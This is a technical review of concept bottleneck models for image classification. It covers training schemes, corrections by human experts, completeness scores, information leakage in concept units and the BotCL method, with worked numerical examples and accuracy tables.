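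The concept errors for birds look small partly because most attributes are absent from most birds. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reporting an absence, separates the models more clearly, at 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probe. Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining network trained on the x-rays. Its concept RMSE was 0.68, the same as the ordinary network's, so learning concepts by reconstruction had not brought them closer to the radiologists' concepts.

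Good concepts can also reduce the need for labelled images. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified linear version of the problem to see why. As the dataset grows, the ratio of the independent model's excess error to the ordinary model's is at most

[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the labels and the concepts. With k/d = 0.1, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The advantage disappears as the concepts become noisier.

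Another experiment tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one type of scene for training, then changed which scene went with which species for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent. Several species share each concept, so during training a concept appears against several backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them. A concept found in only one species would not have had this protection.

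### Correcting concepts by hand

The bottleneck's main benefit was that an expert could intervene by correcting the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their annotated values and recomputing the label. On knee X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The training scheme affected how much a correction helped. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once all ten concepts had been replaced with their true values, because its f had been trained on true values. In a joint model with λ too low, at 0.01, the same replacement slightly increased the error, because the model's units no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

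Corrections also worked less well when f was a single linear layer instead of a small nonlinear network, even though the two had similar errors before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The result is awkward for anyone who wants both effective corrections and readable class weights, because the linear layer provides those weights.

On the bird task, an expert's answer of "yes" has no obvious logit, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. The independent and sequential models improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. The joint model, which was the most accurate of the three before any corrections, did not improve. Passing probabilities to f instead of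 logits fixed this, but raised the joint model's initial error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and its answers come from the species' standard list of attributes, so each correction also hints at which species the bird is. The x-ray corrections are more realistic because they come from assessments of each knee, mostly by one radiologist.

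The choice between training schemes remains unsettled. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found joint training consistently better and kept the percentile rule, while *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) used sequential training as a compromise between accuracy and leakage. Leakage may not come from joint training alone, since *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found similar leakage under both schemes and attributed it to missing concepts.

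Recent methods are also designed to get more from each correction. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that putting the most useful concepts first reduces the effort of intervention by an order of magnitude compared with unordered baselines. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting one concept also updates the others in proportion to how closely they are related to it.

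### How much of the accuracy do the concepts recover?

A concept can matter to a prediction without being enough to produce it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defined a score for whether a whole set of concepts is enough to produce a network's predictions. The score applies to a trained network, split at some layer into a lower part and an upper part h. The concepts are directions in that layer, as in TCAV.

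For each image, the method measures how strongly each patch points in each concept's direction and sets weak values to zero. A small network g then learns to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept scores, written v(x), and h computes a prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

A_concepts is the highest accuracy that any choice of g can achieve from v(x), A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network that separates two classes is 90 per cent accurate, and the best g reaches 80 per cent using only its concepts, then η = (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75, which means the concepts recover three quarters of the network's improvement over guessing.

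The same calculation gives a rough completeness score for the bird results. With 200 species, chance accuracy is 0.5 per cent. The independent bottleneck was 76.0 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 82.5 per cent, so subtracting chance from each gives 75.5/82.0, or 0.92. The score is only rough because the two figures come from separately trained networks, but it suggests that the 112 attributes cover most of what the ordinary network can use.

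Yeh and colleagues use the XOR function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, to show why concepts need to be scored as a whole set. If each input is a fair coin flip, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the output. A set missing one input therefore has completeness 0, and the full set has completeness 1. TCAV might miss such concepts because it measures only the slope of the output along one concept at a time.

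Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the score among the concepts, with completeness in place of the model's output, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Suppose a yellow head alone has a completeness of 0.6, black wings alone 0.4, and both together 0.75. The head adds 0.6 if it is counted first and 0.35 if it is counted after the wings, so its share is the average, 0.475. The wings add 0.4 or 0.15, so their share is 0.275. The shares add up to 0.75, and each is smaller than the concept's separate score because the two concepts partly duplicate each other.

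Yeh and colleagues also searched for concepts that maximise completeness, with an extra term that keeps each concept's closest patches similar. They tested the search on artificial images in which 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels. People who looked at the closest patches identified all five shapes, compared with an average of three with ACE.

In a film-review classifier with 90 per cent accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Their ConceptSHAP values were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97, so they can't be an exact division of the completeness score. They also don't measure how strongly a concept moves a prediction. Adding phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", to the reviews lowered the average prediction score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second concept lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had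 the larger ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps more with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses.

A set of concepts can be highly complete without being understandable. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) measure incompleteness as the smallest error with which any function of the concepts can reproduce the network's output. They prove that this error is at most L times the error in reconstructing the layer's activations, where L limits how fast the upper part's output can change as those activations change. Concepts that reconstruct the activations perfectly are therefore complete, even if people can't understand them. For example, a list of every unit in the layer would be complete but wouldn't be a useful explanation.

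### Which concepts, and who labels them?

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that the need for annotated concepts is the most significant barrier to using concept bottleneck models, because a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. Of the 123 papers since 2020 whose datasets they counted, 72 used CUB.

Annotation costs limited the knee data. Radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for patients with signs of arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues had to assume that these concepts were absent in everyone else. This made the two lowest severity grades indistinguishable by their concepts, so they merged them. They note, however, that annotation can be cheap when a doctor already has to look at the image, especially if the alternative is an invasive procedure on another patient.

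The concepts that people pay to have labelled may not be the ones a task needs. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of invented robots, whose class was determined by a known rule. An ordinary network was 88 per cent accurate. A bottleneck model with the correct concepts started at 84.5 per cent and reached 92.0 per cent after its concept predictions were perfectly corrected. They then trained a model on the concepts that annotators would have listed from a sample containing only six of the ten foot types. It started at 77.6 per cent and reached only 85.7 per cent, even with every concept corrected. If a robot had one of the other four foot types, the correct answer to every question about feet was "no", and the model had no concept that described the foot.

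A direct connection from the image to the label could supply the missing information. But Koh and colleagues point out that a user could then no longer correct a concept cleanly, because the concept might also influence the prediction through that connection. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three later designs that let extra image information through, and none beat the ordinary network with the incomplete concept set, even after perfect corrections.

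Completeness can show that a set of concepts is missing something, but not what to add. It can't always guide a search either. In the XOR example, someone who tested candidate concepts one at a time would see no improvement until the last one, and so could discard every concept the task needs.

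## Extra information in the concept layer, from 2021

In a soft model, an activation of 0.73 for "black wings" can contain information about the species beyond whether the wings are black. This extra information, called leakage, affects both the class weights and the corrections a user makes by hand.

### Predicting a label from irrelevant concepts

Joint training encourages leakage, because any information in the concept units that helps predict the label lowers the label loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs when the concept units are trained without the label.

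Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", and a classifier that received the true values could only guess. The researchers trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69 per cent of the time.

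A concept's probability carries extra information because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, so the probability roughly indicates where the image lies among all the others. The "is a 4" activation had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Even concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

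Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concept units for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues scored models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A network that received the true signs of the two quantities reached 0.875, the best possible score without the third. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the sign of the missing quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

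Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for whatever was missing, but it didn't reliably learn the third quantity, and the named units still carried information about one another. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated also failed, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

### Misleading weights and harmful corrections

Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. But a network can learn to give cats a slightly higher value for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this example to explain why leakage matters, and some invented numbers make the damage easier to see. Let the final layer compute

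cat score − dog score = 100 × (fur − tail)

A photograph of a dog with fur at 0.90 and tail at 0.92 gets a score of −2, which the softmax turns into an 88 per cent probability of "dog". The prediction is right, but the weights imply that fur is strong evidence for a cat. This happens because the weights apply to activations that no longer measure the concepts they are named after. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiment with three quantities, where the trained final layer made one concept look more important than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

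Corrections go wrong for the same reason. If a user confirms that the dog has fur by setting fur to 1, the difference becomes 100 × (1 − 0.92) = 8, and the model is almost certain that the dog is a cat. If she then confirms the tail, the difference is 0 and the model can't decide. Both corrections were true, but they removed the only information that separated the two classes.

Havasi and colleagues argue that soft models use leakage to compensate for two deficiencies that limit hard models. One is an incomplete concept set, and the other is that the network predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent that some combinations, such as fur and scales, don't occur together.

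For the incomplete set, they add a side channel, a few unlabelled yes-or-no concepts that the network learns for itself. A user who wants a prediction based only on the named concepts can leave it out, in which case a small extra network fills in typical values for the unlabelled ones. They also propose a score for how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is the information that the true concepts c provide about the label y, and the denominator is the information that c and the image x provide together. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score compares accuracies instead, so it can reach 1 even when the image does add information.

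### Hard concepts that depend on one another

A hard model passes only yes or no to the final layer, so it can't use the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 the way a soft model can. Havasi and colleagues' hard model still accounts for uncertainty by drawing yes-or-no answers at random according to the concept probabilities, making a prediction from each draw and averaging the results. Raising the probability of fur from 0.90 to 0.92 changes the answer in 2 per cent of draws, so it can change the probability of any class by at most 2 percentage points, however large the weights are. In the soft model above, the weights multiplied the same difference by 100.

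A layer of many hard concepts can carry a lot of information, even though each concept holds at most one bit. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8 bits, and 112 hard concepts can hold up to 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the same warning and adds that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene.

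The accuracy lost by using a hard model instead of a soft one depends on the set-up. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on CUB of 70.8 per cent for a jointly trained soft model and 65.0 per cent for a hard one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.5 and 67.3 per cent, so the hard model lost almost no accuracy.

Hard models can recover some accuracy by modelling how concepts depend on one another. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves fur and scales at 0.5 each. A model that draws them separately gives the animal both in a quarter of draws and neither in another quarter. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction takes the earlier answers into account:

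p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) × …

Once the model has sampled fur as present, the probability of scales can fall to nearly zero. A user's correction to one concept should update the others in the same way, but users don't correct concepts in the order the model samples them. If a user corrects the tenth concept, the first nine should change too, and the model can only approximate that update by sampling.

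Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, put a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts' logits, so that changing one shifts the others without a fixed order. No formula gives the exact update after a correction, so the model sets the corrected concept's logit to a plausible value and adjusts the others accordingly. When the prediction for the corrected concept was very uncertain, this can shift the others too far. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few true corrections.

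The latent class model replaces the Gaussian with a list of typical concept combinations, called latent classes, which it learns without using the species labels. For each image it estimates how likely each latent class is, and how likely each concept is within it. For example, let a bird be equally likely to belong to an "all black" class, where a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, or to a "mixed" class, where they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The black throat starts at 0.5. If a user confirms the black crown, Bayes' rule raises the "all black" class to

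0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

and the black throat rises to about 0.75. The update is exact and needs one multiplication per latent class.

On CUB this model was 72.4 per cent accurate before any corrections, compared with 69.9 for the stochastic model. Five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9 per cent, compared with 87.5 for the stochastic model and 76.8 for an ordinary hard model. These gains are probably due largely to how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. They gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the data contain at most 200 combinations, and a model that has learned them can nearly identify the species from a few confirmed concepts. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a pretrained model labelled each photograph separately. Accuracy averaged over all stages of correction was 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.0 for the stochastic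 model.

### Scoring leakage

A direct way to measure leakage is to compare what the predicted and the true concepts reveal about the label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this the concepts-task leakage score. For one concept, with true value c and activation ĉ, it is

I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits. Take four equally common species and a model with these activations:

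| Species | Black wings | Red breast | Activation for black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.73 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.05 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.05 |

Identifying one of the four species takes 2 bits. The true value of "black wings" halves the options, so it provides 1 bit, or 0.5 after dividing by H(y). The activation identifies species 1 and 2 exactly but doesn't distinguish species 3 from species 4, so it provides 1.5 bits on average, or 0.75 after dividing. The leakage score is the difference, 0.25. If the model rounded its activations to 0 or 1, the score would be 0.

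Parisini and colleagues' second score, interconcept leakage, measures what a concept's activation reveals about other concepts. In the table, knowing whether a bird really has black wings doesn't help predict whether it has a red breast. But a "black wings" activation of 0.95 implies a red breast and 0.73 rules one out, so the unit carries half a bit of information about red breasts that it shouldn't.

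According to Parisini and colleagues, the two scores strongly predict how models respond to interventions, and do so better than existing measures. However, subtraction can underestimate leakage, because the information lost through the concept detector's mistakes can cancel out the information that leaks in. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information the soft activations give about the label once the hard concepts are known. In the table, this is also half a bit. For real models, all these measures are estimates because the activations are continuous.

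The scores are most useful for models in which leakage is hard to see. Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The network computes one vector for "present", e⁺, and one for "absent", e⁻, and passes on a mixture:

e = p e⁺ + (1 − p) e⁻

where p is the concept's probability. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0. Both vectors still come from the image and can hold anything the network found there, so the extra information survives the correction. That helps accuracy, but it costs the reader the class weights. Even if the final layer is linear, a class has a separate weight for every entry of the vector and no single number for the concept. Parisini and colleagues found that these models also leak information between concepts, in addition to the information about the label that the design lets through on purpose.

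### Training a unit to carry only its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each concept to be recoverable from its unit, but the unit can also contain other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

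Interventions then have no clear definition. If the "black wings" unit also encodes the background, knowing that the wings are black doesn't determine what value the unit should take. Almudévar and colleagues regard Koh and colleagues' rule, which uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training logits, as a workaround for this.

Their own model adds a penalty that works in the opposite direction to the concept loss. A small extra component predicts the unit's value z from the concept label c alone, and training penalises the gap between the predicted and actual values. This minimises I(z; x | c), the information the unit carries about the image beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If one black-winged species gets 3 and another gets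 1, the second incurs a squared error of 4. The penalty disappears only when all black-winged birds get the same value. Training also adds random noise to each unit, so the model can't use very small differences in value to encode extra information. A user who corrects a concept sets the unit to 3 or −3.

Leakage still lowers the label loss, so the result depends on the penalty's weight in training. When the concept set is incomplete, removing leakage also removes information needed to predict the label.

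Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(x; c), all the information that the predicted concepts carry about the image. This penalty is less selective, because it also counts against information a concept is meant to carry, such as whether a bird has black wings. Another term in their objective rewards concepts for carrying information about the label, which leaking units do well. On CUB, their training raised class accuracy in all seven models they tried, for example from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for the joint soft model and from 64.4 to 69.1 for the independent hard one. Their best concept model reached 77.8 per cent on CUB, compared with 91.9 for an ordinary network. On a dataset of animal photographs the results were mixed, and the autoregressive model lost up to 0.8 points.

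### The case for letting information through

These remedies all treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the original paper on concept embedding models, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is necessary. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only those concepts can't be accurate if the label depends on something they leave out. People are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a cleaner explanation.

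He calls leakage benign when the model retains the information about the label that the concepts lack, and keeps the information about each concept in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that penalises wrong predictions made with every concept set to its true value.

His main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. It compared a strict bottleneck model, which used independent training, with a hybrid model that had 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts and used the new loss. The strict model was 47.6 per cent accurate and the hybrid 73.3 per cent, and they detected the concepts about equally well. Corrections also raised the hybrid's accuracy.

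Espinosa Zarlenga then compared their class weights by listing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 he found between two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the new loss, only 2.01 of the hybrid's five matched. He asks why anyone should call the strict model interpretable and not the hybrid.

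The overlap is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a similar way, but it doesn't show how much the unnamed units contribute. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 points to a score, while 500 units with a weight of 0.1 can add up to 50. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units contribute a lot. The strict model got 52.4 per cent of the test birds wrong, and the hybrid must have classified at least 49 per cent of those birds correctly. For the birds that only the hybrid got right, a list of named concepts probably omits something that determined the classification.

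Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same concepts explains no more. This is a fair defence of the hybrid design, because it keeps the extra information in separate units. If the final layer is linear, one can add up the unnamed units' contributions to a class and show the total beside the concepts, so that readers know how partial the explanation is. This is impossible when a concept and leaked information share a single activation, such as 0.73.

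A later paper weakened the argument about interventions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proved that correcting concepts to their true values can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the conditions can't guarantee useful corrections without a suitable final layer, but the final layer in the proof is the best possible one for the model's uncorrected activations. The harm arises because this layer has learned which combinations of concepts and extra information go together, and a correction changes the concept but not the extra information.

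People also rarely correct every concept, but the loss he proposed covers only the state in which all are right. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models trained with his loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved predictions on average, but 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through a state that was worse than no correction. This figure counts any rise in the average prediction loss, however small, and the typical worst rise was only 0.0054. In models trained without his loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198.

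Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the label, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary. Verghese and colleagues therefore added another penalty for cases where correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. This cut the typical worst rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent, with accuracy almost unchanged at 78.1 per cent.

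## Learning the concepts together with the classifier, 2023

Self-explaining networks and ProtoPNet learn concepts without annotation, but self-explaining networks have no fixed class weights, and ProtoPNet needs separate concepts for every class. The Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, avoids both problems. It learns one short list of concepts that all classes share, produces a concept map for each concept, and computes the class scores with a single linear layer. It is trained with only class labels.

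### From patches to concept activations

The user fixes the number of concepts before training, usually at 20 or 50. Each concept has a prototype, which is a vector learned during training. Unlike a prototype in ProtoPNet, it doesn't have to match a patch of a real photograph, so no single picture defines the concept.

A ResNet-18 backbone turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. BotCL shortens each vector from 512 numbers to 128 and adds a code for its position in the grid. Two small networks, Q and K, then transform the prototype and the patch vectors so that a dot product can measure how well they match. For concept j and patch m:

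a_j(m) = σ(Q(c_j) · K(f_m + p_m))

t_j = tanh(Σ_m a_j(m))

s = Wt

Here c_j is the prototype, f_m is the patch's vector and p_m is the position code. The sigmoid σ keeps each attention value a_j(m) between 0 and 1. The 49 values for one concept form its concept map. The function tanh leaves small positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1. The final layer has no constant term, so if every activation is 0, every class gets the same score, 0.

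The first step adapts slot attention, from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A slot is a vector that gathers information from part of an image. In the original method, as *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes it, the slots compete for each patch through a softmax, so the patch's attention weights add up to 1 across the slots. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The cycle repeats three times by default, according to *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024).

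A softmax across slots can't represent a patch that matches none of them. If a patch matches two slots equally badly, with a score of −3 each, the softmax still gives each slot an attention of 0.5, while the sigmoid gives each 0.05. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) explains that BotCL uses only the sigmoid for photographs, so several concepts can cover the same patch, such as one for colour and another for texture. For handwritten digits, where overlap makes less sense, BotCL multiplies the sigmoid by a softmax across concepts.

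### Faint maps and large areas

Suppose a concept has an attention of 0.9 on one patch, 0.3 on the next and 0 elsewhere. The sum is 1.2, and the activation is tanh(1.2) = 0.83. If the attention is instead 0.02 on each of the 49 patches, the sum is 0.98 and the activation is 0.75. The final layer receives similar numbers in both cases, although the first attention map marks a place in the photograph and the second is almost blank.

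Wang and colleagues count a concept as activated when t is above 0.5. An average attention of just over 0.011 per patch reaches this threshold, so a concept can count as activated even when a reader would notice nothing in its map. The activation stays below 0.1 only if the average attention is under about 0.002.

The activation also grows with the area a concept occupies. One patch with full attention gives 0.76 and two give 0.96, so a yellow head photographed from close up can get a higher activation than the same head at a distance. The final layer can use that difference, which is a form of leakage. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when accuracy fell after they strengthened the penalty that pushes activations towards 0 or 1. They attributed the drop to the loss of information such as a concept's area. BotCL builds on *SCOUTER* (2020), a slot-attention classifier, but lacks its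 loss term for controlling the size of the highlighted regions.

### What each training loss prevents

The classification loss alone would reward any activations that separate the classes, whatever they stood for. BotCL therefore adds four terms:

L = L_class + 0.1 L_R + 0.01 L_con + 0.05 L_dis + 0.1 L_qua

L_R has two versions. The reconstruction version, used for digits, has a decoder D, as in self-explaining networks, and its loss is the squared error ‖D(t) − x‖². This prevents the concepts from discarding what the image looks like. It works for digits because their parts stay in place. For example, a 7 nearly always has its sharp angle at the upper right. A bird, however, can be anywhere in a photograph, and a list of activations doesn't contain its position.

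For photographs, BotCL uses a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images. It first rescales the activations to u = 2t − 1, so that a present concept counts as 1 and an absent one as −1. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(u · u′) if the classes are the same

−log(1 − σ(u · u′)) if they differ

The loss prevents images of one class from having unrelated sets of concepts, and images of different classes from having the same set. Wang and colleagues call it self-supervision, which normally means training without labels, but they note that it uses the same class labels as the classification loss.

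When the activations are close to 0 or 1, the product u · u′ is the number of concepts on which two images agree minus the number on which they disagree. A shared absence counts as agreement, so with 50 concepts, two birds that each have five concepts and none in common still agree on 40 absences. Their product is 30, and the loss treats them as far too similar. The loss is low only if birds of different species disagree on more than half of the concepts. At most 26 patterns of 50 yes-or-no concepts can all differ that much from one another, so with 200 species the loss can't be low for every pair. The loss also discourages explanations with only a few concepts present, and it pushes closely related species apart even if they look alike.

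The consistency term L_con discourages a concept from covering heads in some photographs and feet in others. For each image, BotCL sums the patch vectors, weighted by the concept's attention, into one concept feature. L_con rewards similarity between these features across the images in which the concept is most active. The distinctiveness term L_dis penalises different concepts for having similar average features, so that they don't all cover the head. Both terms compare the network's internal vectors, so, as with ProtoPNet, patches that count as similar may not look alike to a person.

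The quantization term L_qua averages (|u| − 1)² over the concepts. It is zero when an activation is exactly 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it discourages values that don't clearly mark a concept as present or absent. It doesn't correct the faint map in the example above, because it pushes an activation of 0.75 toward 1.

Wang and colleagues varied the weight of each term. The contrastive loss raised accuracy on birds considerably. Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness terms barely affected accuracy on photographs. Removing these terms lowered accuracy slightly on birds, and training failed when their weights were too large. The researchers' explanation is that different sets of concepts can classify about equally well. If so, accuracy gives little reason to prefer the set that people can understand.

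### Reading a photograph of a blackbird

Wang and colleagues trained a small model with 20 concepts on 50 bird species and applied it to a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird. A reader can first look at the 20 concept maps, which show where the model detected each concept in the photograph. To see what a concept covers in general, the reader can then look at the ten training images that activate it most. For instance, one concept consistently highlights legs, and another highlights wings.

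Next come the class weights. Most of the blackbird's score comes from two concepts, which seem to cover the breast and the head.

The last step is to remove a concept by setting its activation to 0, as in the test where switching off the head concept brought up more black-headed birds. The change in the class scores is exact for the final layer, but it doesn't show what the network would compute for a photograph of a blackbird without a yellow head, because the other activations might differ in that photograph too.

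With digits, the decoder can draw the effect of removing a concept. When Wang and colleagues switched off a concept on the lower part of a 9's vertical stroke, the decoder drew something like a 0. Switching off another concept turned 7s into 9s. They suggest that this concept marks the absence of the stroke that would close the circle. A map can show where such a concept is, but few readers would guess from a bright patch that it stands for a missing stroke.

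### Accuracy

The main comparison used all 200 bird species and the first 200 classes of ImageNet, with 50 concepts each. The plain network used the same kind of backbone with an ordinary linear classifier. For k-means, Wang and colleagues clustered the backbone's patch vectors and used the cluster centres as concepts.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.988 |
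| k-means concepts | 0.063 | 0.427 | 0.781 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.985 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.725 | 0.752 | 0.981 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.983 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.980 |

BotCL with the contrastive loss beat the plain network by 0.9 percentage points on both sets of photographs. On CUB, that is about 52 of the 5,794 test images. The comparison gives only one figure per model, with no spread between training runs, so the lead could be partly luck. The plain network also trained without the contrastive loss, which might have helped it too, so the comparison doesn't show that the concepts themselves caused the gain. It does show that a bottleneck of 50 learned concepts need not reduce accuracy on tasks of this size.

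With 50 concepts, BotCL became less accurate than the plain network when the number of ImageNet classes exceeded 200. In tests with 50 classes, accuracy peaked at 150 concepts for birds and 100 for ImageNet, and training failed with 300 or more.

### Why accuracy can't show that concepts mean anything

Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 classes its own. A linear layer without a constant term can tell the classes apart from these combinations, provided no class uses the all-zero pattern. Each class's weights are its pattern of 0s and 1s divided by the square root of the number of 1s. An image with a class's exact pattern then always scores highest for that class. For example, the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) give the weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (1, 0, 0). An image with activations (1, 1, 0) scores 1.41 for the first class and 1 for the second, while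 an image with activations (1, 0, 0) scores 0.71 for the first and 1 for the second.

The concepts in such a code can be arbitrary. The first concept could mean "one of these hundred species", even if those species share no visible property, and the classifier would still be perfect. BotCL's 50 concepts are far more than such a code needs, and the contrastive loss rewards activations that identify the class. This doesn't prove that BotCL learned an arbitrary code, and its maps suggest that it often didn't. But evidence that the concepts have meaning has to come from tests other than classification accuracy.

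### The planted-shapes test

One such test uses artificial images in which the relevant elements are known. Wang and colleagues regenerated a dataset that Yeh and colleagues had designed, with 18,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Each image contains some of 15 shapes in random colours, placed in separate cells of a 7 by 7 grid that matches the backbone's grid. Five of the shapes determine 15 labels through logical rules, and the other ten are noise. For example, one label applies whenever the third shape is present, and another applies when exactly one of the second and third shapes is present.

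A concept covers a shape in an image if its highlighted area includes more than 90 per cent of the shape. Wang and colleagues matched each of the five shapes with the concept that covered it best overall, then computed three scores:

- Completeness is how often the matched concept covers its shape.
- Purity is the concept's coverage of its own shape divided by its total coverage of all five.
- Distinctiveness is how much the matched concepts differ in the shapes they cover.

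| Concepts | Method | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | k-means | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
| 5 | BotCL | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| 15 | k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| 15 | BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |

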